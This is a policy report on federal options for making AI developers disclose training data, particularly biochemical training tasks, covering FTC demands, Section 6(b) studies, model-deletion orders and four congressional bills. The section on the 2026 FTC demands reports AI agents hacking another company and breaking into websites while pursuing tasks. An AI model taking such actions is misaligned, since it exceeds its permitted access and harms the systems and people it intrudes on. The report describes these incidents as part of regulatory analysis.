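Deception is the easier ground for a demand. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. Suppose a developer tells customers that it removed hazardous virology from its training data, but a former employee says it ran the filter on only a tenth of the text. The FTC could describe the suspected violation in a sentence and demand the filter's settings and deletion counts. The law firm ArentFox Schiff saw a similar purpose in the safety questions the agency sent OpenAI, since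 the answers might contradict the company's public statements (*Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*, 2023).

The victims of an attack would not need to have read the claim, because the customers would be the ones deceived. The FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to those customers. A drug company might well choose a model partly for its safeguards, but someone who wants help with email probably would not.

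A bigger weakness is that a developer can avoid this route by saying less. An investigator could check OpenAI's statement that it gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 no specific training in virology. Anthropic's two sentences about the training data for Claude Opus 5.5 mention filtering in general terms, which leaves much less to check. If the FTC relied on deception alone, the most open developers would face the greatest legal risk, and their lawyers would have a reason to delete the useful parts of system cards.

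The FTC could instead argue that a practice is unfair, regardless of what the company had said about it. It would have to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. An epidemic would clearly be a substantial injury, and people could not avoid it by switching to a different chatbot.

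It is less clear whether people who don't use the product count as "consumers", though the FTC has some support for saying they do. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court held Neovi liable for letting people create cheques with its software without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used the software to draw on other people's accounts, so many of the victims were not Neovi's customers. A nearby section of the U.S. Code also lets courts order redress for injury to "consumers or other persons." A developer could reply that Congress included "other persons" there but left them out of the unfairness test.

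Even if the FTC won that argument, it would still have to show that injury was likely. Neovi's software had already helped fraudsters on a large scale, whereas a case about biological weapons would rely on a forecast, and experts still disagree about how much a model helps a novice. The developer's conduct would also lead to injury only through a criminal's actions. The FTC would then have to weigh the benefits of the practice it challenged. Training on toxicity records would be hard to call unfair, given its value in drug discovery. Releasing a highly capable model without safeguards would be easier to challenge, but evidence about the safeguards might then matter more than the training data.

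The current FTC also seems unlikely to bring an unfairness case about biological weapons, which would be a very novel use of the law. In 2024 the agency accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving users the means to produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the chairman, dissented, and in December 2025 the agency set aside the resulting order. In 2026 Mufarrige, an FTC official, said that the agency was concentrating on statutes Congress had specifically charged it with enforcing, "rather than focus on novel applications of the law."

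The FTC can send a civil investigative demand (CID) without having a winning case. Courts rarely decide at that stage whether the law covers the conduct, so a plausible theory might be enough to get the records. But if the agency had no realistic prospect of acting on them, it would be using an enforcement power to run a biosecurity study, even though Section 6(b) already lets it run studies.

### Comparing the options

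Of the FTC's existing powers, a Section 6(b) order is better for learning what biochemical tasks several developers use in training, while a civil investigative demand (CID) is better for investigating a specific doubt about one company's claims. Both depend on the FTC deciding to ask. A standing legal duty would require developers to report regularly or before release without being asked, but Congress would probably have to create it.

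| | Civil investigative demand | Section 6(b) order | Standing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | The FTC suspects a violation and states the law that applies | The FTC decides to study a practice, with or without suspicion | A date or event set in law, such as a model's release |
| **Scope** | Records and answers relevant to the suspected violation, including from third parties | Business practices of the companies it selects, often fewer than ten | Whatever developers and data Congress chooses, potentially including nonprofits |
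| **Speed** | The FTC sets the deadline, but a petition or court case can delay answers | 45 days for answers in the October 2026 orders, and longer for findings | Slow to enact, after which reports arrive on schedule |
| **Recurrence** | A new demand each time | One-off or annual, at the FTC's choice | Automatic while the law remains in force |

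## What the FTC has demanded from AI developers since 2023

Since 2023 the FTC has sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Section 6(b) orders to most of the large American AI companies. Its 2023 demand to OpenAI is the best-documented case of the agency asking what a model was trained on. That demand was about privacy and false statements, and it hardly touched on biology.

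### The 2023 demand to OpenAI

In July 2023 the FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand. Such investigations are normally confidential, but the Washington Post obtained a partly redacted copy of the demand and published it on 13 July. The demand contained 49 questions and requests for 17 classes of documents, according to *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023) by the law firm Mintz. Gizmodo's *The Feds Are Investigating ChatGPT’s Hallucination Problem* reports that the FTC wanted records going back to 1 June 2020.

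According to Alston & Bird, another law firm, OpenAI had to describe in detail the data it used to train each language-model product it had made available. Separate answers would let an official compare the models. Anthropic's public descriptions of its recent models are identical apart from the names, so they would not have met this demand.

The FTC also asked for a list of every data source, including websites, outside suppliers and scraping tools (programs that copy web pages in bulk), according to The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023). A biosecurity official might pick out an archive of virology papers or a dataset bought from a laboratory from a full list, but would have to find it among a huge number of ordinary websites. The list alone would not show how much of the training that source accounted for.

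The FTC also asked OpenAI which content categories and languages were in the data, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz that the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published. The answer's usefulness would depend on how OpenAI categorized its material. If the categories were books, web pages and code, the answer would not show whether the data included a virology textbook.

The FTC also asked for OpenAI's policies for identifying and vetting sources, according to CIO Dive. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit says the agency also asked how far the company had reviewed the content of its training data. No one can read a dataset of that size, so an honest answer would probably describe automatic filters and some samples that staff had checked.

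The FTC's most specific question was about personal information. According to ArentFox Schiff, the agency asked OpenAI to describe every step it took to remove this information from the training data, including details that identify someone only when combined with others. OpenAI had said publicly that it removed personal information "where feasible", without specifying how much remained. The same question about hazardous virology would have covered much of what O'Brien and colleagues found missing from developers' public statements about filtering.

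The FTC also required OpenAI to explain its later stages of training, including fine-tuning, retraining and reinforcement learning from human feedback (Weisenberger, 2023, *FTC Launches Anticipated Investigation of OpenAI Inc*). It asked who took part and how OpenAI supervised them. The answer could have revealed, for example, that the company had paid chemists to rate the model's work.

But it might have missed practice tasks that a program scores automatically. OpenAI could have described those tasks when answering about retraining, though none of these published accounts mentions a question about them. The gap was probably small in 2023. Developers now get more of their gains from post-training, so an agency that reused the same questions could miss much of a model's practice on biochemical tasks.

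The FTC asked for detail by model, source and type of content, and published accounts mention no request for a breakdown by document or task. Outsiders cannot be sure of the exact scope because the Post's copy seems to be incomplete. According to Alston & Bird, the FTC's definition of a large language model is in a part that nobody has released.

### Why the FTC wanted to know

The FTC said it was investigating whether OpenAI had engaged in "unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices", and whether it had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices that risked harm to consumers, including harm to their reputations. Mintz places the training-data questions under privacy and security.

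Both subjects had come up in recent incidents. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and some payment details. ChatGPT had also generated false accusations against real people, and a Georgia radio host had sued OpenAI after the chatbot allegedly linked him to an embezzlement case. According to *FTC Launches Investigation into OpenAI* (Logan, 2023), an advocacy group called the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the FTC in March 2023 to investigate the company.

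ArentFox Schiff suggested a legal theory that would explain the FTC's interest in scraping. If someone posts family news on a social media site for one purpose, the FTC might argue that a company breaks Section 5 by using it for another, such as training a model. The theory would not apply well to most biological data. A bacterium's protein sequence is nobody's personal information, so a privacy investigation would give the FTC little reason to ask about it. Medical records and human DNA would be exceptions, but they are a small part of what worries biosecurity researchers.

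The FTC's demands touched on weapons once, when it asked about complaints that OpenAI's models had caused any of the "safety challenges" in the system card for GPT-4, the company's leading model at the time. Those challenges included the spread of conventional and unconventional weapons, and "unconventional" usually covers biological and chemical ones. They also included false information, bias, cyberattacks and job losses, so the FTC seems to have adopted OpenAI's whole list without singling out weapons. A question about complaints is also poorly suited to biological weapons, since a regulator would want to know about the danger before anyone had cause to complain.

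According to Gizmodo, the FTC also asked OpenAI for examples of models it had decided not to launch because of safety concerns, a question better suited to that purpose. A developer that had held back a model because of its chemistry capabilities would have had to disclose that. The FTC could then have asked about that model's training data, although its stated reasons for investigating might not have covered such a request.

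### Cruz's objections and the unknown outcome

News of the demand broke the day Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, appeared before the House Judiciary Committee. Republican members accused her of being too aggressive towards technology companies, Hamilton (2023) reported. According to ETCentric, Khan told the committee that companies were feeding services like ChatGPT a huge amount of data with "no checks on what type of data is being inserted". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the leak did not help build trust.

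The most detailed objection came from Cruz, who was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2023 he sent Khan eight questions and gave her two weeks to answer. (ChatGPT, he said, had helped to draft the letter.)

Cruz argued that Congress had never told the FTC to regulate AI, and that the agency had traditionally acted on the harm a product's use causes, not on its design. He compared the investigation to regulating the design of mobile phones to stop unwanted sales calls. The comparison works better as an objection to design rules than to requests for information, because the FTC can hardly check a phone company's claim that its handsets block unwanted calls without asking how the blocking works. Cruz's objection would be stronger against a demand for information about biological weapons, because that inquiry would rest largely on a forecast, whereas in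 2023 the FTC could point to a data leak and a lawsuit.

Cruz's second objection was about free speech. According to his letter, FTC staff had told the committee in June that they were looking for ways to find out whether training data was biased, discriminatory or full of misinformation. Cruz thought this would mean policing what people are entitled to say, because models learn from what people have written. He has a point about misinformation, since an official who decides whether a dataset contains it is judging other people's opinions. Asking whether a developer trained a model on protein design tasks is different, because that concerns what the developer did. Asking which virology papers the developer removed would be closer to what Cruz feared, especially if the FTC then said which papers it should have removed.

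Cruz also asked whether, before sending the demand, the FTC had evidence that OpenAI had violated Section 5. The law does not require such evidence, and Cruz roughly describes the lower standard earlier in the letter.

His questions about procedure were fairer. He asked who had signed the demand, whether the commissioners had voted on it, and whether it relied on an omnibus resolution, which authorises a whole class of investigations in advance. Needing only one commissioner's signature would help a regulator worried about a model due for release in a few weeks, but it also lets one official's priorities decide what every developer has to answer.

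Nobody outside the FTC and OpenAI seems to know how the investigation ended. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, published in 2026, mentions the 2023 demand but not the outcome. The FTC may have closed the case without announcing it, used the material in later work, or left the investigation open. OpenAI's answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company could identify all its sources, how long that took, or whether FTC staff learned anything useful from the list.

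The change of administration in 2025 made the outcome even harder to predict. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for a review of every FTC investigation begun under the previous administration, to ensure that none relied on legal theories that would "unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for a review of past orders and settlements, and for changes to any that imposed such a burden. The call to review investigations applied to the OpenAI investigation, but the FTC has not said publicly what it decided. The FTC did cite the plan when it set aside one of its past orders, against Rytr.

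A company facing a slow and expensive demand could easily conclude from this that it should negotiate over the details and wait for the next election. Such delay matters more for a biosecurity programme than for an ordinary consumer case, because officials would want comparable information about each new model, year after year.

### Partnerships and companion chatbots

In its first Section 6(b) study of the AI industry, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in January 2024 to report within 45 days on three sets of multibillion-dollar investments. It asked for the investment agreements and for information on who had a say over new products and how the companies competed for the inputs that generative AI needs.

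Data is one of those inputs, but antitrust lawyers and biosecurity officials need to know different things about it. Suppose a developer bought exclusive rights to a laboratory's measurements of how thousands of proteins behave. An antitrust lawyer would care that rivals could not get the measurements, while a biosecurity official would care what the model learned to do with them. The official might learn almost nothing about that from the purchase contract.

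The FTC's orders also asked the companies for any related information they had given to other government bodies, including foreign ones. A biosecurity study could use a similar request to collect whatever developers had already written about their training data for European regulators, so engineers would not have to write it again.

FTC staff published their report in January 2025, about a year after the orders. They found that the deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked, make it costly for developers to switch suppliers, and affect access to computing power and skilled engineers. The study shows that the FTC can get confidential answers from competing developers and use them to produce a public report, though slowly.

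The second study concerned companion chatbots, which people talk to as they might to a friend. In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, according to MLex's *US FTC begins probe of AI-powered chatbots under wide-ranging 6(b) authority* (2025). The FTC asked how the companies measured, tested and monitored harm to children and teenagers, how they developed and approved characters, what they told users about the risks, and how they shared users' data with third parties.

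This study came closer to safety testing because the companies had to explain how they looked for harm before and after release. A biosecurity agency could structure its questions the same way. But chatbot companies can look for harm to teenagers in conversations their users have already had, while testing whether a model would help someone develop a weapon requires specialists and harmless substitute tasks. The FTC has experience asking about harm to users, but nothing in either study suggests that it has staff who could assess a company's answers about weapons testing.

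Both studies also show the value of sending the same questions to several companies at once. OpenAI received the 2023 demand and both sets of orders, and in the 2025 order the FTC instructed recipients to tell staff if they had already supplied the same information. An agency that asked about biochemical training would probably find that it already held a little relevant material, collected for other reasons and described in other terms.

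### The 2026 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC's largest known investigation of AI developers began in the summer of 2026. According to an unnamed source in the Indian Express report, the agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI systems had hacked another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and others then made similar disclosures. The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September.

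On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. That list does not include training data. This account is weaker evidence than the leaked 2023 text, because nobody has published the new demands and Curi relied on someone familiar with them. The demands could contain many questions that her source did not mention.

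Some of the subjects could raise questions about training. If an AI agent broke into a website while trying to complete a task, an investigator might reasonably ask whether its training had rewarded that sort of behaviour. Answering would require records of practice tasks and how the developer scored them, the same kind of records a biosecurity regulator would want. But the FTC would be looking for tasks that taught a model to ignore limits, and might have no reason to ask about a protein-folding exercise.

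The investigation has grown since then. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*), and an agency spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public the same day, and told investors in the filing that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in such filings, but this warning suggests that Anthropic takes seriously the possibility of consequences beyond a fine.

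The FTC has also included METR, an evaluation organisation, in the inquiry, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both used METR to analyse incidents involving their agents, so the FTC can compare a company's account with an outside evaluator's notes. It may have no comparable source for training data, since METR and similar groups mostly see finished models.

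Infobae reports that the FTC had announced no legal action against either company by early November. FTC chairman Ferguson outlined his general approach at an event in September. He objected to treating AI systems as if they were people, and argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. On that view, it is natural to investigate the developer's choices, and how it trains the system is among the most important.

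Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that has told the whole industry to report safety incidents immediately. It is unclear what law, if any, makes that instruction binding. Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed some of their earlier notices, according to press accounts cited by Infobae, so the government evidently does not expect developers to report every problem voluntarily. An incident report is easier to define than a training-data report because a specific event triggers it. A developer can add biochemical tasks to a model's training for months without any event that would prompt a report.

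### Orders to delete models

The FTC has also made companies delete models built with data they should not have had or used. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer hand over illegal profits. The reasoning is that deleting only the data would let a company keep most of the benefit.

The FTC announced one of the first such settlements in January 2021, with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The agency alleged that the company had misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their photos, had used faces from those photos to develop its own recognition technology, and had kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those people's photos and videos, as well as the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures.

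In March 2022 the government settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app offered to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected personal information without proper consent from parents. They paid $1.5 million, deleted the data they had collected illegally from children under 13 and had to destroy any algorithms derived from it.

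Rite Aid's December 2023 settlement with the FTC covered how the company had used facial recognition as well as how it had obtained its data. The pharmacy chain had used the technology to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent errors. Staff had followed, searched or publicly accused customers after false matches. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years and to delete the images it had collected for the system, along with any algorithms developed from them.

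These cases give developers a practical reason to keep good records of their training data. If the FTC finds that one dataset was unlawful, a company that can show which models were trained on it may lose only those models, rather than having to argue about all of them. When one model is trained on another's outputs, a developer might delete the first and still be selling the second. A record that traces data from its source to each finished model would help with a deletion order, and would also help a biosecurity official identify which models were trained on a particular virology dataset.

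The legal basis is much less useful for biology. The FTC acted against Everalbum and WW because of how they had obtained or used personal data. A developer that downloads viral genomes from a public database has probably broken no rule, so the FTC would have no comparable violation to remedy. The Rite Aid case is a closer match because the FTC objected to the harm that a badly managed system did to people, but that harm had already happened in the company's own shops. All three companies also settled, so no judge decided whether the FTC could have forced them to delete a model. None of the cases involved a large general model, which might cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and have thousands of businesses relying on it.

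### How far the precedent goes

The FTC's demands to AI developers are a precedent in the loose sense that the agency has asked about training data before. It could cite them if a developer claimed that a request for its data sources was unheard of. The demands have not publicly produced a precedent in the usual legal sense, which is a court decision that later courts follow, on training data.

That argument would be strongest for a demand like the one in 2023, with questions about the sources, content types, vetting and filtering of each model's training data. It would be weaker for a demand for the number of protein-design problems a model had attempted during reinforcement learning. No known FTC demand to an AI developer has been that detailed, and no public evidence shows that a company could answer one within a few weeks. All of these demands were also one-offs, so they set no precedent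 for regular reporting.

The FTC would also need a new reason for asking, and a company's public promises might supply one. Soon after the 2023 demand, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models for misuse and share information with governments about dangerous abilities. Alston & Bird suggested that the FTC might treat a broken commitment as unfair or deceptive. According to the Indian Express, leading developers signed another White House pledge in September 2026 to put in place safety systems against major risks such as the creation of chemical weapons.

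If one of those companies ignored its pledge, the obvious records for the FTC to demand would be about its safety systems. Training data would be relevant mainly if the company had presented data filtering as one of those systems.

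## Drafting a standing federal duty to report

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to make AI developers report regularly on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and members of Congress have since proposed several bills that could replace it.

### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industries important to national defence. His order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (calculations), more than any developer was known to have used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

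The lower threshold mattered because biological models need much less computing power than general ones. EvolutionaryScale trained its largest ESM3 model with slightly more than 10²⁴ operations. Under the general threshold alone, the company could have used about 90 times as many operations without having to report the training.

Companies had to report their current and planned "activities related to training", how they protected their models from theft, who held the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to draw out dangerous behaviour. The order mentioned tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. It did not mention the contents of the training data, although the use of biological data helped determine which companies had to report. An official could have argued that choosing data is an activity related to training, but a company could have answered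 with a schedule and a list of computing clusters, without describing its data.

In September 2024 Commerce's export-control bureau proposed a rule to make the duty permanent. Every quarter, companies would tell the bureau about any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The rule listed much the same topics as the order, but added other information about safety, reliability or national security risks. That addition would have let officials ask which biochemical tasks a model had been trained on. But the proposal seems to have dropped the lower biological threshold, so they could have asked only about the largest models.

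Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Any president can end a duty that rests on an executive order, which is the main reason to ask Congress for a law.

### Four bills

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate in September 2025. In March 2026, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* in the House with one Republican and one Democratic co-sponsor. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill whose text dates from July. The newest bill is the AI Systems Transparency Act, which two Democratic and two Republican senators announced on 24 September 2026, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold,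 2026).

| Bill | Agency | When developers report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | FTC | Before commercial release and during the model's life | Existing penalties under the FTC Act |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | When the department asks | At least $1 million a day, and no release without compliance |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Department | By the time of release, plus quarterly risk summaries from large developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
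| AI Systems Transparency Act | FTC | For each new model or substantial change | FTC enforcement |

### Who would have to report

Beyer's bill, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and none sets a lower one for biology. The FRONTIER Act also reserves most of its duties for developers that have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Beyer's bill would also cover a model with more than 10 million monthly users, or one that performs well at tasks that could seriously threaten public health or security.

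That last test looks well suited to biology, but Beyer's bill applies only to "foundation models", which it defines as models trained on broad data and designed for general use. The FRONTIER Act has a similar definition. A model trained only on proteins would probably fit neither. The largest ESM3 model, which would have fallen under Biden's order, would therefore fall outside all three bills, however good it was at designing viral proteins.

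The agencies would have little room to correct this. The FTC could change the thresholds in Beyer's bill by regulation, but not the definition of a foundation model. Commerce could raise the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act but not lower them. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the models covered, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it.

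Both House bills deal better with general models that developers adapt for biology, because they count the computing power used for the original model as well as for later training. OpenAI could not keep a model like GPT-Rosalind-5.5 below the threshold by counting only the small amount of training it added to GPT-5.5.

Beyer's bill would also extend the FTC's reach to nonprofits, removing the agency's difficulty with organisations like the Arc Institute. But it exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the term. A regulator would lose little information if Evo 2 were exempt, since its developers published the training data. It would lose much more if a company could qualify by publishing a model's weights while keeping the data secret. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, so officials would have good reason to want to know what it had already learned. The Hawley-Blumenthal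 bill treats an open-source release like any other, and WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* reports that the AI Systems Transparency Act would cover both open and closed models.

### When the report is due

A report before training would give officials the most time but the least reliable information, because developers change their plans. A report at release would be more accurate, but by then a company may have used the model internally for months. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this delay by requiring large developers to summarise the risks of their internal use every three months.

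The Act is weaker on later training. Developers must report again after a "substantial modification", but the Act defines this as a significant change in how the model is deployed, such as a new feature or the release of its weights. Suppose a company spent three months training an existing model on chemistry tasks, then offered it through the same app at the same price. Its lawyers could argue that the deployment had not changed. Commerce would have to close this gap in the detailed criteria, if the Act's wording allowed it.

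Beyer's bill handles the same case well. The developer of a model built on an earlier one would link to the earlier model's disclosure and report any "significant change, retraining, or adaptation". The developer of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would therefore describe the added life-sciences training separately, which is the most useful part of the disclosure for a biosecurity official.

No reports would arrive soon, though. The FTC would have a year to write the rules, which would take effect 90 days later.

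### What the data clauses would reveal

Beyer's bill is the only one of the four known to require regular reports on training data. Developers would have to provide "a sufficiently detailed summary of the sources of training data" and a "broad description" of its size and composition. The bill does not say what purpose the summary must be detailed enough to serve, and neither requirement would make a company name the biochemical tasks it trained a model on. A developer could truthfully list scientific papers, public databases, licensed datasets and synthetic data, and an official still could not tell whether the model had been trained on protein design tasks.

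The FTC could do better when it wrote the rules. The description of the data's composition must cover demographics, language and "other attribute information", and the agency could decide that this last category includes scientific subject matter. It would also have to decide whether practice tasks count as training data, which the bill defines only as the data on which the model was trained. The FTC would have to consult the Commerce Department and the White House science office, among others, but the bill names no health or biosecurity agency. The bill mentions biological weapons only in a paragraph about how models perform in tests and respond to risky questions.

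Companies could also redact parts of their FTC submissions if necessary to protect public safety or national security, but they would have to briefly justify each redaction. Even so, a developer might redact the description of its virology training, which is the part a biosecurity official would most need to read.

The Energy Secretary would have much broader access under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The department could request "data used to train" a model and "detailed information regarding the training", as well as the code and the weights. This material could reveal biochemical tasks, but the department would have to know what to ask for, since a few thousand chemistry problems would be hard to find among the trillions of words in a full pre-training dataset. The department could also request only what its testing programme needed. That programme would look for loss of control and "a risk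 of weaponization" by foreign adversaries, terrorist organisations and others, and the bill never mentions biology.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not list training data among the items developers would report, even though its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with chemical and biological weapons. A developer would publish the model's languages, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, among other things. These disclosures are close to those Alston & Bird describe in California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the risks of the most advanced models.

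Commerce could still obtain the data indirectly. The biggest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess how they manage risk. The assessors could see any records they reasonably needed. After each assessment, the developer would send Commerce a report, and the department could expand the report's required contents by regulation. It could use this power to require a list of biochemical tasks, though only from the few companies above both financial thresholds.

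According to WGMD, the AI Systems Transparency Act would make companies disclose "what data their models collect", their safeguards for users, and their measures against misuse. As described, the act would require a developer to explain what it does with people's conversations, but not what its model was trained on.

Other proposals in Congress do concern training data, but they are about copyright. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill that would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer trained a model on their work. A list of copyrighted works might include a virology textbook, but it would leave out most DNA sequences and any practice tasks the developer wrote.

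### Penalties

Beyer's bill creates no new penalties, as Alston & Bird note, but it would expose companies to existing ones by treating a missing report as a violation of an FTC rule. A company that knowingly violates an FTC rule can owe more than $50,000 for each violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts separately. By contrast, a company that breaks Section 5 of the FTC Act for the first time usually faces no civil fine.

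A year of such fines would total about $18 million. That is less than 0.4% of revenue for a developer that takes in $5 billion a year, and the company might well pay it to keep a valuable dataset secret. The minimum fine in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would total $365 million over the same period.

The ban on releasing a model would probably worry developers more, and it would give officials a lot of power in any dispute over what the law requires. If the Energy Department asked for every biology document in a training set and the company offered a summary, the company would risk breaking the law by releasing its model before the two settled the dispute. A ban would be easier to justify if Congress first specified a short report that developers could be sure they had completed.

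### Which agency should receive it

Beyer presents his bill mainly as consumer protection. In FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*, he argues that it would help people decide whether to trust a model, and he worries about bias in decisions on housing, loans and medical care. The bill's endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Mental Health America, according to Capitol Releases. The FTC is a natural choice to administer a consumer-protection law, but it would need to hire or borrow people who could interpret a list of protein-design tasks.

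Companies may also distrust the FTC. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the agency, told Bloomberg Government that they might welcome a federal standard but be wary of FTC rulemaking while critics accuse the agency of politicisation (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*). That concern is reasonable, given the court fights over the FTC's demands to Media Matters and to medical groups.

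Commerce has more relevant experience. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology works on testing AI models, and its export-control staff already handle confidential information about chemical and biological equipment. The FRONTIER Act would add an Under Secretary for AI Security to run the new system.

But Commerce also promotes American business, and its independence is in dispute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the department's agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected chip smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce would face similar pressure if it had to question AI developers about their most valuable data.

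The argument for choosing the Department of Energy is that its national laboratories employ scientists with security clearances and have long experience of keeping weapons information secret. However, the department has little experience of regulating software companies. According to FedScoop, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the department's testing programme as Trump was moving away from his predecessor's emphasis on AI safety. Their bill would also have the department develop options for controlling superintelligent AI, "including potential nationalization". That would give companies a reason to resist handing their code, weights and training data to the officials developing those options.

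It would probably be best to divide the work among agencies, much as Kolt and colleagues suggested. Commerce could receive the reports and share the biological and chemical parts with specialists at Energy and the health agencies, while the FTC pursued companies that lied to their customers. The drawback is that more people would see the reports, and Congress would have to state clearly who was responsible for acting on them.

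### Cost and innovation

Developers have resisted bills that would make them list copyrighted training material. PYMNTS attributes this to the cost and difficulty of identifying tens of millions of works, and to fear of lawsuits from their owners. The cost objection would also apply strongly to a law that made companies classify every document by biological subject. It would apply less to a law that made them list the biochemical tasks they deliberately added, because their staff had to build or buy those tasks.

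A rough calculation suggests that reporting would take a much larger share of a small company's money than of a large one's. If a developer employed ten people for three years to prepare its reports, at $400,000 a year each, it would spend $12 million. That is 1.2% of the $1 billion in AI spending that makes a company a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. A start-up that had raised $30 million to build a protein model would spend 40% of that money on reports. A lower threshold for biological models would therefore need a much shorter form. Beyer's bill offers small and new businesses a template, meetings with a technical adviser and three months without penalties, but the FTC would still have to make the report manageable.

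A reporting duty could also discourage useful work. If officials questioned developers more closely for listing many chemistry tasks, a developer might drop some of those tasks, including ones that would have helped people design safer drugs. It might also keep vaguer records. Officials could reduce the pressure to drop tasks by making clear that a long list is not evidence of wrongdoing, but they could not remove it, because the report is meant to help them choose which models to examine.

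The industry does not oppose disclosure in general. TechNet, a leading industry group, told Bloomberg Government that its members support federal transparency rules that build public trust and speed up innovation. That statement does not commit them to supporting a confidential list of practice tasks, which is much harder to support than a published summary.

### Overriding state laws

One thing companies want from a federal law is relief from state laws. Since January 2026, for example, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish documentation describing their training data when they release or significantly update a system, according to CADE Project's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*.

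Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI, partly by withholding federal funds. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. In March 2026, the White House again called on Congress to override state AI laws, arguing that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would harm American innovation. Senator Brian Schatz and five colleagues responded with a bill to repeal the order (Maui Now, *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*, 2026). Schatz argued that the federal government should not penalise states for acting when Congress has not yet done so.

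The patchwork argument has some force for training data. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so if 50 states each defined a dataset differently, it would have to describe the same material repeatedly. This supports a common form, but it does not justify removing state duties where no federal duty replaces them.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have done that for biochemical training. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose a model's training where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk, and from requiring access to training data for audits of that risk. California's general law would probably survive, because it is not about catastrophic risk. The text would block a state from requiring developers to disclose which virology tasks a model was trained on, although federal law would not require that disclosure either.

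Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups objected to this kind of bargain in a letter to Senate leaders that September. They asked for binding federal standards that would leave states free to go further. Trahan has since moved towards their position. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues describe, she was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November to override only state laws that are less strict. In principle, a state could then require a biochemical task report. The Politico report also mentions new disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build other models, and more incident reporting, but nothing about training data.

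### Where the bills stood in December 2026

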